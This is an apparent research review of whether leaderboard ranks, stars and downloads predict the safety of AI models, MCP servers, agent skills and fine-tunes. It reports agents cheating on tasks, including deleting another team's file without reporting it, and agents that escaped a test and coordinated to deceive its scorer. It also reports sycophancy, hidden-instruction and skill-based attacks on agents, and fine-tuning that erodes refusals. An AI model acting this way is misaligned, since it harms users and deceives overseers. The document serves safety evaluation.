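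Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, updated on 30 April 2026, still allows developers to test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before its release. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, which Singh and colleagues also recommended. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until "enough" people have voted on the model after release.

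The rules don't define "enough". LMArena had earlier mentioned 2,000 new votes. If a model already had 3,000 votes from private testing and LMArena kept them, 2,000 new ones would leave about three-fifths of the original error, so an 11-point advantage would shrink to about 7 points.

### A lead that depended on two votes

Even without manipulation or private testing, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the order of the top models. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

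Both votes were upsets, in which one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Unexpected results have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score. If the formula gives the favourite a 90% chance of winning, a loss counts nine times as much against its score as a win counts towards it. A stronger AI model reviewed the two votes and rated them as untypical of most users' preferences. The Decoder quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, as suggesting the voters might have misclicked or not been paying attention.

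The researchers used a fast approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed those votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The reported changes are certain, although the method may miss other cases. The researchers deliberately looked for the worst possible pair of votes, and removing two at random would almost never matter. The result also shows that the two models were close enough to be considered tied, which a reader who saw only the ranks would not have known.

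The leader was harder to change on other leaderboards. Changing it took 28 of 29,845 votes on a version of Arena for images, and 61 of 24,469 on one for web search. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. MT-bench covered only six models, so wider gaps between them may partly explain the higher percentage. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and having someone check the votes.

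### What voters reward

Even if nobody cheated and every score were exact, a leaderboard rank would show which model people prefer in a conversation. It could not reveal malicious code or security flaws, because voters see neither the model's files nor the software that runs it. It could reflect how the model behaves, but only as far as a voter can tell from an answer.

Many votes have little to do with safety. Huang, Shen and colleagues note that the main topics on Chatbot Arena included poetry writing and film recommendations. Min and colleagues write that the site adjusts for answer length and style, which can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

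When safety does come up, votes can favour the less safe model. If a visitor asks for help with something illegal and one model refuses, the visitor may well vote for the other. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that refusals on ethical grounds won much less often than ordinary answers. Ethical refusals also did worse than technical ones, such as a model saying it cannot open a link. Voters were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive or the model explained its refusal in detail.

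A model that helps with every harmful request and one that refuses them all could have almost the same score. Suppose that two models are equally good on 98% of prompts and that the other 2% (an invented figure) ask for something harmful. If one model refuses all the harmful requests and loses every one of those votes, it still wins 49% of the votes overall, which puts it about 7 points behind. That could lower its rank by a place or two near the top, but it would hardly matter further down.

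Voters are right to mark down a model that refuses to answer a harmless question, but an Arena vote doesn't record whether the voter disliked that kind of refusal or the refusal of a harmful request. Safety testers can measure the two separately. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering similar harmless ones. If it rewarded only the first, a model that refused everything would come first.

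People may also prefer a model that flatters them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

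According to OpenAI, the update's training made new use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

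These were ratings from ChatGPT users, not Arena votes, so the episode can't show how much flattery raises an Arena score. But both record whether people like an answer soon after reading it, and neither shows whether the advice turned out well a month later.

### Whether highly ranked models cheat less

Rank and safety could still go together if the companies that make the most capable models also train them most carefully. Some recent evidence supports this. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without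 reporting what it had done.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
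| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third for general capability, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These three models cheated in 8.0%, 4.1% and 0.8% of runs, far less than the models at the bottom of the table. Someone who chose any of the three for its capability would therefore have got a model that cheated comparatively little. But Artificial Analysis ranks models by tests of ability, whereas Arena uses votes, so this doesn't show that choosing a model with a high Arena rank would have worked as well.

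The cheating rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so its exact rank among the better models is uncertain, but the gap between those models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and follows a written conflict-of-interest policy.

A developer's name is a less reliable guide to how its models behave than the table may suggest. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5, and the cheating rates of Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. OpenAI had the lowest rates in December, but in July its agents had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive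 the test's automatic scorer.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no such clear progress among slightly older models. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules of a cybersecurity task or went outside the task's limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in 475 runs each. Chance alone could produce these differences, so they don't show that the newer models cheated less. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs. AISI warns that the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model and "not just raw capability", according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

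Models also rank differently depending on the kind of safety being tested. Gray Swan's tracker includes a test of whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can take control of an agent. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on this test, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in about one in eight of AISI's runs, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that it was one of two models that withstood every attempt to make them help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks in a test by the research organisation FAR.AI. Across the four leading models FAR.AI tested, the cost of getting past a model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold.

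*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety scores with capability more systematically and found that many tests presented as measures of safety correlate strongly with general capability, while others correlate weakly or negatively. For example, a more capable model is more likely to answer factual questions truthfully, but it is also more likely to know things that would help someone build a weapon. Whether a high capability rank suggests a safer model therefore depends on which danger matters to the person choosing. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models and describes it as still unclear whether advances in capability have brought matching improvements in safety.

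A less prominent model can be the safest on a given measure. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested how often attackers could get harmful answers from models by persisting over several messages. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a small model built for speed and low cost, was the most resistant. About 8% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with about 73% on Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro.

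## Surveys of agent tools: whether popular ones have fewer security flaws

Most agent tools have public source code, so researchers can check directly whether the popular ones have fewer security flaws. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) did this for the public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, and could get source code from GitHub for 14,353 of them. Most of the others either named no GitHub repository or pointed to one that no longer existed.

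Kraishan's scanner searched the code for 31 patterns, each suggesting one of eight kinds of flaw. To find out how often the scanner was right, Kraishan checked 294 warnings and 120 files without warnings by hand. The warnings included 42 for each of the seven kinds of flaw that the scanner had reported.

| Kind of flaw | Servers flagged | Warnings that were correct | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
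| Open to the network without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Relies on other packages without fixing their versions | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches any web address it receives | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Lets a request smuggle in system commands | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Takes broader permissions than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Handles passwords or keys carelessly | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
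| Passes a caller's credentials to other services | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Hides instructions to the AI model in a tool's description | 0% | – | – |

Kraishan rates four of these as high-severity: open network access, smuggled commands, passed-on credentials and hidden instructions. The scanner found at least one of the four in 11.1% of servers. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that the true figure is about 7.6%, nearly all of it open network access.

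Only 56% of the scanner's warnings in the hand check were correct. That figure gives equal weight to rare and common kinds of flaw, so it understates the scanner's accuracy on the most common serious kind, where 71% of warnings were correct. Kraishan alone judged the warnings, however, and a second reader might have disagreed.

Even a correct warning doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw, because Kraishan read code and never ran a server. A server that accepts connections without a login may still be unreachable behind a company's firewall. Live tests give stronger evidence. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes such tests on 414 internet-facing servers, and 68 of the flaws they uncovered received entries in GitHub's database of security advisories.

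Kraishan's results are about carelessness by honest developers. Only the four patterns for hidden instructions were meant to detect deliberate deception of an AI model. They matched nothing, but they would have missed disguised instructions.

### Stars and serious flaws

Kraishan found almost no relationship between a server's GitHub stars and its flaws. The rank correlation between stars and the number of warnings was 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero, and weighting the warnings by severity made little difference.

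Kraishan also sorted the servers by stars and divided them into ten equal groups. High-severity warnings were most common in the second-lowest group, at 18.6%. The rate then fell, rose again in the eighth and ninth groups, and dropped to its lowest point, 7.5%, in the top group. The lowest group had a rate of about 10.7%, judging by Kraishan's comparison of the top and bottom groups.

Almost exactly half of the servers scanned (7,156) have no stars, so the four lowest groups must consist entirely of such servers. Kraishan suggests that servers in the second-lowest group may be visible enough to attract users but not reviewers, but this is unlikely because they are no more visible than those in the lowest group. The servers with no stars were sorted into groups by something other than popularity, possibly their order in the data. If so, a few publishers with many similar servers could have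 produced the peak.

The drop in the top group is more believable. In the top tenth, 7.5% of servers have a high-severity warning, compared with about 11.5% of all the others. A server picked at random from the top tenth is therefore about a third less likely to have such a warning than one picked from the rest.

The real advantage could be larger or smaller than this. About 3.5 percentage points of the overall 11.1% are false alarms. If false alarms were equally common at every level of popularity, the true rate in the top group would be about 4%, roughly half the true average. But the scanner read at most 40 files from each repository, and popular servers tend to be larger, so it probably missed more of their flaws.

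### Why 1,000 stars can seem to matter so much

Popularity looks much more protective when Kraishan compares servers of the same size and age. When a server's star count plus one (added to include servers with no stars) is about 2.7 times as high, its odds of having a high-severity warning are 22% lower. The odds are the probability of having such a warning divided by the probability of not having one.

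For a server with 1,000 stars, that logarithm is about 6.9, so its odds of a high-severity warning are 0.78^6.9, or about 0.18, times those of an otherwise identical server with no stars. If the server with no stars had an 11% chance of such a warning, the one with 1,000 stars would have about a 2% chance.

But a server with 1,000 stars usually has more code than one with none, and each increase of one in the logarithm of the number of files multiplies the odds of a warning by 1.94. Suppose the unpopular server has two files and the popular one has 40. The difference in size multiplies the popular server's odds by about 5.7, and its stars multiply them by 0.18, so the two servers are about equally likely to have a warning. The raw correlation between stars and warnings can therefore be zero even though, among similar servers, those with more stars seem less likely to have a warning.

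Older repositories, like larger ones, are more likely to have a high-severity warning. A repository ten times as old as another has roughly twice the odds, and older projects have had more time to collect stars.

A developer choosing between two servers of similar size and age can therefore take some reassurance from stars. Sorting a list by stars alone also brings up large and old servers, so a developer who does this should expect an advantage closer to the modest one seen in the top group. The estimate for 1,000 stars is also uncertain. Few servers have that many, and the typical server in the census has one, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that stars have the same proportional effect at every level.

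Some of the effect of size may come from the scanner, since more code gives it more chances to raise false alarms as well as to find real flaws. Stars, size, age and the other features in Kraishan's analysis together explain little of the variation between servers. The model's pseudo-R² is 0.05, and a value near zero means that it predicts hardly better than the overall average would.

Other visible features were more informative than stars. Among servers that declared SSE, an outdated method of connecting to clients, 44% had a high-severity warning, compared with 12% of those that used its replacement. Kraishan thinks the old method may be a sign of poor maintenance.

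### A second survey with a different flaw

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) looked for a flaw that Kraishan's patterns did not cover. Many MCP servers hold a user's permission to use another service, such as an email account. A server should check who is making each request before it uses that permission. A server with this flaw checks only once, or never, and then acts for any program that can reach it.

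The researchers analysed code from 6,137 servers and ran some of them to settle unclear cases. They counted a server as secure if it checked properly on every request.

| GitHub stars | Servers classified | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | about 4,630 | 48.1% |
| 50–100 | about 320 | 39.2% |
| 100–500 | about 330 | 45.8% |
| 500–1,000 | 58 | 50.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 66 | 34.8% |

The most popular servers did worst, but there were only 66 of them. Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate is about 24% to 47%. The next most popular group, which was similarly small, did best. The results therefore don't support the idea that popular servers are better, and they are only weak evidence that popular servers are worse.

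The paper reports that 46.4% of servers were insecure (2,846 of 6,137). The breakdown by stars covers only about 5,400 servers, 53% of which were insecure.

Huang, Dai and colleagues also examined 87 popular MCP projects, each with more than 1,000 stars, for flaws they could report to the developers. Eight (9%) had login or permission problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely. That is much lower than the 65% of very popular servers that failed the automated check, presumably because many servers that fail the check don't let an attacker do anything so serious. Other people had already reported two of the eight projects' problems to the developers.

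### A count earned by an earlier version

Both surveys examined each server at a single point in time. A server's code may have changed by the time someone installs it, but its stars carry over to each new version.

Kraishan measured how often this happens among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, 51% had changed their description, their software packages or the internet address they connect to. In 41%, at least one change was what Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. 370 servers, or 4%, had moved to a different host while keeping the same registry name. The protocol does not notify people who have already installed a server when this happens.

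Most of these changes are probably harmless. The description changed on 36% of the servers, and any rewording counts as a silent change, even a spelling correction. Kraishan also believes that most of the 370 moves were routine. However, neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a developer who has changed hosting companies from an attacker who has taken over the server.

The registry also omits the most important information, the definitions of a server's tools, which tell an AI model what each tool does and how to call it. A publisher can change these definitions without leaving a trace in the registry, so the true rate of change may be higher than Kraishan's figures.

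Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, so a developer who inspected one of them might have installed a different version later that day.

Even if many users can find a tool's faults, they therefore have to start looking again with each version. When a publisher releases an update, nobody has used it yet, even if the tool's page shows 20,000 downloads. The first people to install it end up testing it, and automatic updates may deliver it to thousands of others before anyone notices a problem.

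Frequent change may also be a warning sign. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity warning. The changes may not have caused the flaws, and Kraishan suggests that disorganised development may explain both.

### Two trusted packages that turned harmful

In September 2025 the publisher of the npm package postmark-mcp used an update to steal email. The package let AI agents send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to the security company Koi, the first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The emails could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

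Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. The publisher had copied code from Postmark's real project and used the same name. Nobody knows whether he planned the theft from the start or decided on it later. Either way, every download of the earlier versions made the package look more trustworthy but gave no information about version 1.0.16.

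Koi says the package had 1,500 downloads a week. It guesses that 20% of those downloads were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives a total of about 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. If that is correct, 1,500 downloads can't have been typical for a week. Koi's estimate also treats every active download as a separate organisation.

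LiteLLM, a Python package that developers use to connect their programs to AI models, had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to an access token stolen through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used.

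The attackers uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the project's code on GitHub remained clean. A developer who read that code carefully or checked the project's stars would have found no sign of the attack. The project's popularity was genuine. LiteLLM later checked its releases from the preceding months and found them clean too, so earlier users had been right to trust it.

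PyPI blocked both malicious versions of LiteLLM 46 minutes after the first one appeared. By then they had been downloaded 46,996 times, according to FutureSearch. At its usual rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded about 100,000 times in that period, so roughly half of the downloads during the attack may have been of a malicious version. FutureSearch also found that 2,337 other packages depended on LiteLLM, and that 88% of them allowed the malicious versions, while the rest required older ones.

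Many of those downloads probably came from automated systems that build and test software, but these systems often hold valuable credentials that attackers could still steal.

Popularity can attract this kind of attack, because a thief with a stolen token gains much more from a package with 95 million monthly downloads than from one with few users. But popularity may also help people discover an attack sooner. PyPI stopped the LiteLLM attack in under an hour, while the harmful version of postmark-mcp entered a public database of malicious packages nine days after its release, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Two cases can't establish that popular packages usually get a faster response, and the LiteLLM attack still exposed far more people.

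### How many agent skills are malicious

Malicious code is a more immediate problem on ClawHub, where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill in early 2026. In February, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,984 skills in a technical report for the security company Snyk. Their scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%). It counted hidden or deceptive instructions, malicious code, and downloads from suspicious sources as critical.

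The researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious. The true number was probably higher, because they did not have time to review every skill the scanner had flagged. The headline of the company's announcement (Snyk, 2026) refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads", but according to its text, this is the number of skills with any kind of security issue, including careless handling of passwords.

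Other estimates of the share of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 0.9% to 12%. *ClawdPwned* also reports 1.9%, with 49 probably malicious skills among 2,556. *ASTELD* (2026) cites an audit by Koi that found 341 among 2,857, or 12%, and a later scan by the security company Bitdefender that found at least 824 among about 10,700, or 8%. By 20 April the registry had grown to 66,157 skills, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 of them as malicious, or 0.9%.

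Counts vary partly because the methods differ, but much of the variation comes from a few very active publishers. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 malicious skills, 354 of them published by a single account, hightower6eu. A count that includes this account's uploads will be several times higher than one that leaves them out.

### How popular the malicious skills were

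Most of hightower6eu's 354 skills had few downloads. Together they had almost 7,000, an average of about 20 each. The account published many copies of the same skill under slightly different names, such as 28 versions of an "auto-updater". More than 60 copies of a YouTube skill had just over 400 downloads in total. A developer who followed Vercel's advice to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs would have avoided nearly all of these skills.

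Some malicious skills did become popular. One called "clawhub" posed as an official program for managing skills and had 7,743 downloads when Snyk found it on 2 February, according to Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*. ClawHub removed it the next day. The attacker soon uploaded a copy called "clawdhub1", which had nearly 100 installs when Snyk published its warning.

*From magic to malware* (Meller, 2026), an article on the blog of the password manager 1Password, reports that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time, one for Twitter, was also malicious. Its instructions included installing a "required dependency", which was a program that steals passwords and browser sessions from Mac computers.

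A minimum download count would therefore have filtered out most malicious skills in early February 2026, but anyone who sorted the registry by downloads would have seen a malicious skill at the top of the list.

Some of these downloads were probably fake. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

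### The top 100 skills on skills.sh

Snyk also scanned the 100 most used skills on skills.sh and found no critical issues. If critical issues had been as common there as on ClawHub, the scanner should have found about 13. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say this is consistent with the idea that popularity helps good skills rise to the top.

Snyk's announcement says the company deliberately tuned its scanner to avoid false alarms on widely used, legitimate skills. The technical report also treats the top 100 skills as legitimate, and uses the absence of critical warnings among them to show that the scanner has no false positives. That absence can't also be independent evidence that popular skills are safe.

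The two groups also came from different registries, and Snyk did not scan the less popular skills on skills.sh. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the top 100 did better because they were popular or because skills.sh had fewer malicious skills overall. Even if each of the top 100 had a 1.9% chance of being malicious, there would be about a 15% chance of finding none.

The top skills also had some less serious problems. The scanner found that 5% handled passwords or keys unsafely and 9% read material from outsiders, such as web pages or social media posts. An attacker could hide instructions in that material and take control of an agent through an honest skill. Both problems were more common on ClawHub, at 7.1% and 17.7%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that popularity is "currently not a safe proxy for security", partly because attackers can inflate download counts.

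### Comparing popular and unpopular skills in the same registry

In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared security flaws in more and less popular skills, which is not possible with Snyk's data. In July and August 2026, they used AI models to read every file in 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. They also ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment. They divided each marketplace's skills into three bands by popularity.

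| Marketplace and measure | Least popular band | Middle band | Most popular band |
|---|---|---|---|
| skillsmp, signs of malice | 5.8% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| ClawHub, signs of malice | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| skillsmp, risky capabilities | 35.5% | 38.0% | 42.6% |
| ClawHub, risky capabilities | 62.4% | 68.5% | 69.6% |

On skillsmp, which shows GitHub stars, signs of malice did not clearly vary with popularity. On ClawHub, which shows downloads, signs of malice were less than half as common in the most popular band as in the least popular. The ClawHub result is the best evidence in these surveys that popular skills are less likely to be malicious.

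But the ClawHub result may come from how the researchers built their sample. They began with 862 skills, of which 6.3% showed signs of being malicious, and later added 1,500 chosen by download count. The sizes of the popularity bands suggest that they added 500 skills to each, and that almost all of the first 862 were in the least popular band. If so, the published totals imply that only about six of the 500 skills added to that band were suspicious, or 1.2%, compared with 2.0% in the most popular band. The apparent benefit of popularity would then come from a difference between the earlier and later samples.

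The signs of malice are also uncertain. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, the verdict changed for 16%. About a third of the suspicious skills were openly described as hacking tools, which may endanger other people but not the person who installs them.

Removals may make popular skills look safer in any survey of this kind. By 15 July, two weeks before Pandey and colleagues started scanning, only 23 of the 627 malicious skills that *From Instructions to Exploits* confirmed were still identifiable in ClawHub's records. A malicious skill with thousands of downloads is more likely to attract a complaint than one with 20, so it may disappear sooner. A later survey would then find few malicious skills among the most popular, even if many people had installed one before it was removed.

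The researchers also left out the most popular skills because other people were already examining them closely. Their results therefore can't show whether those skills are safer than the rest, as Kraishan found for the most popular MCP servers.

In both marketplaces, risky capabilities such as running system commands, reading files and using stored passwords were slightly more common in more popular skills. Skills often need these capabilities to do their job, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that widely used skills have more of them because they do more. Even if a popular skill contains nothing malicious, these capabilities can give an attacker who takes it over, as happened with LiteLLM, more ways to cause harm.

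## Safety tests of models and fine-tunes: whether downloads predict behaviour

Researchers can find many of an agent tool's flaws by reading its code, but they have to run a model to learn how it behaves. No published study seems to have tested a large sample of models this way and compared the results with their download counts, so the evidence on whether popular models behave more safely is indirect.

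Safety testing is difficult partly because there are so many models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists testing thousands of models for safety as an unsolved problem, because the models differ in design and new ones appear constantly. Large comparisons exist for other qualities. For example, *Model Hubs and Beyond* compares the performance of 500 sentiment classifiers. About 88% of those models' publishers overstated performance on the model card, so model cards can't replace tests.

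Flaws in how Hugging Face counts downloads do not fully explain the lack of a link between downloads and behaviour. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that, despite these flaws, the counts correlate strongly with all other available usage data. In broad comparisons, a high count therefore probably reflects real use, but a widely used model can still behave badly.

Models from well-known developers can differ greatly in safety. *SafeTune* (2026) tested four small models on harmful requests, apparently 137 each. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful answers to 102 of them, Google's Gemma 3 1B to 74, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B to 10 and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 8. The two safest models often refused without offering a safe alternative. Answers that stayed closer to the request were more likely to be harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.56. If people download the models that give the most relevant answers, popularity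 could favour the less safe ones.

### Fine-tunes of the same base model

A fine-tune can behave very differently from the popular model it came from, even if its training data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on five ordinary datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming tasks), GSM8K (school maths problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

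The researchers trained each model three times on each dataset, each time using 1,600 examples and a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. They then gave every fine-tune the same 288 harmful requests and had an AI judge label the answers. The table shows harmful compliance, the share of requests for which the model provided the harmful help. Each range covers the three seeds.

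| Model | Before | Alpaca | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.4–59.0% | 35.8–42.7% | 0.3% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 24.7–26.4% | 23.3–33.7% | 2.8–3.5% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 63.5–67.7% | 77.4–91.7% | 21.9–25.0% | 22.6–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% | 13.9–15.3% | 4.5–5.9% | 1.7–4.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 19.4–29.2% | 6.9–11.8% | 24.3–35.8% | 0.3% |
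| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 16.3–24.0% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 13.9–16.7% | 0.3–1.0% | 0.3–0.7% |

Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B helped with two of the 288 harmful requests. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, it helped with one. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it helped with 99, 136 or 170, depending on the random seed. Two people could therefore fine-tune the same popular model on the same public data and unintentionally publish models with very different levels of safety.

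The type of fine-tuning data predicts harmful compliance better than the base model's popularity does, but not reliably. Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 fine-tunes, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21. MedQA never raised it that much, and GSM8K did so only for OLMo-2-13B, which went from 1% to between 24% and 36%. The training method matters too. These fine-tunes used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. Training all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters on the three instruction datasets instead produced harmful compliance of 54% to 84%.

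Safety tests of the original models would not have shown which fine-tunes were safest. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused almost all harmful requests, and Gemma-3-12B complied with them about ten times as often as Llama did. After training on Alpaca, however, Gemma complied less often than any of the Llama fine-tunes.

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the training had erased the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They fitted a simple classifier to each original model's internal states and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tunes, including some from further experiments. It still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, even in models that complied with most of the harmful ones. A publisher who checked only whether a fine-tune could identify harmful requests might therefore miss that it had stopped refusing them.

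### When an incoherent answer counts as harmful

Some apparent losses of safety come from how researchers measure safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models on several datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions, which a model learns to answer with a single letter.

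Some Qwen models trained on ARC also answered the unsafe questions with a single letter. Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, marked many of these answers as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help to someone who asks how to commit a crime. In the versions that scored best on ARC, the reported rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49% for Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% for Qwen3-8B.

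This is a good reason to distrust high harm rates for models trained to give very short answers, unless somebody has read their outputs. It does not explain the Alpaca results from Cao and colleagues, whose judge counted incoherent text separately from compliance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues themselves expect little incoherence after training on Alpaca, because it teaches models to write full answers.

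Their results on longer training are harder to reconcile with those of Cao and colleagues. In their tests, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples, about an eighth of one pass through the version of Alpaca that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used, so they may have tested some models when those models were close to their most harmful. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 8% of the questions, down from 27%.

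*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), however, found that a Llama model complied with more unsafe requests the longer it trained on Dolly. The results may differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A model can comply with a risky request by giving harmless advice, which one judge would count as a failure and another would not. In the Dolly experiment, compliance rose while the average toxicity of the answers changed much less. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on Alpaca. Its rate of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes, but its compliance rose overall.

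The choice of questions can also reverse a result. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on one of the four sets of unsafe questions and less safe on another. A model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, so a single test run may mislead.

These objections make the size of any safety loss uncertain, and sometimes its direction. The effect still depends on the base model, the fine-tuning data, the length of training and the test, so the objections don't make a popular base model a better guide to how safe its fine-tunes are.

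### Fine-tunes that people have published

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face, whereas Cao's and Vishnubhotla's teams trained their own. They started with popular base models, ranked by how many models people had built from each. In January 2026, Llama-3.2-1B led its size class with 845 fine-tunes, plus 617 adapters (small sets of extra parameters loaded alongside the base model).

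The researchers used popularity only to decide which base models to consider. They picked the individual fine-tunes by hand, mostly from those with well-documented model cards, and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The results therefore can't show whether popular fine-tunes are safer than unpopular ones. The table compares each fine-tune with the developer's own chat version of the base model, in percentage points. A negative number means the fine-tune did worse. The last column shows the change in how often the fine-tune accepted harmless requests.

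| Fine-tune | Base model | Safety | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama-3.2-1B | −14.2 | −0.8 |
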